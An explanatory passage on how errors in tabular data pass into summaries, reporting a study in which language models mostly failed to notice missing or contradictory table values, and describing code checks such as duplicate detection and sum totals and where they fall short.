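A faithful summary repeats any error in its data. Some errors are visible in the data, such as two rows that give North 460 and 480 visits for the same year. Shi and colleagues tested whether models detect such problems by removing necessary data from tables or adding contradictions, so that the question no longer had a supported answer. A refusal or request for clarification got full credit if it was made for the right reason, and an answer that noted the problem got half credit.

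The best model, GPT-5.5, earned 24% of the available credit. The eight models averaged 16.5% when information was missing and 0.46% when values or column headings conflicted. All the models could run code, but they usually kept calculating once they had found a method that worked. Prompts that warned about damaged data helped, especially with stronger models, but scores remained low.

Code can catch some of these conflicts before the table is given to a model. It can reject duplicate rows for the same region and year, or check that the regions add up to the total. If North's true figure was 480 and the table gave 460 beside a correct total of 920, the sum would be 20 visits short. But if someone had calculated the total from the mistyped figure, the table would show 900 and both checks would pass. Finding that error would require the clinics' own records.
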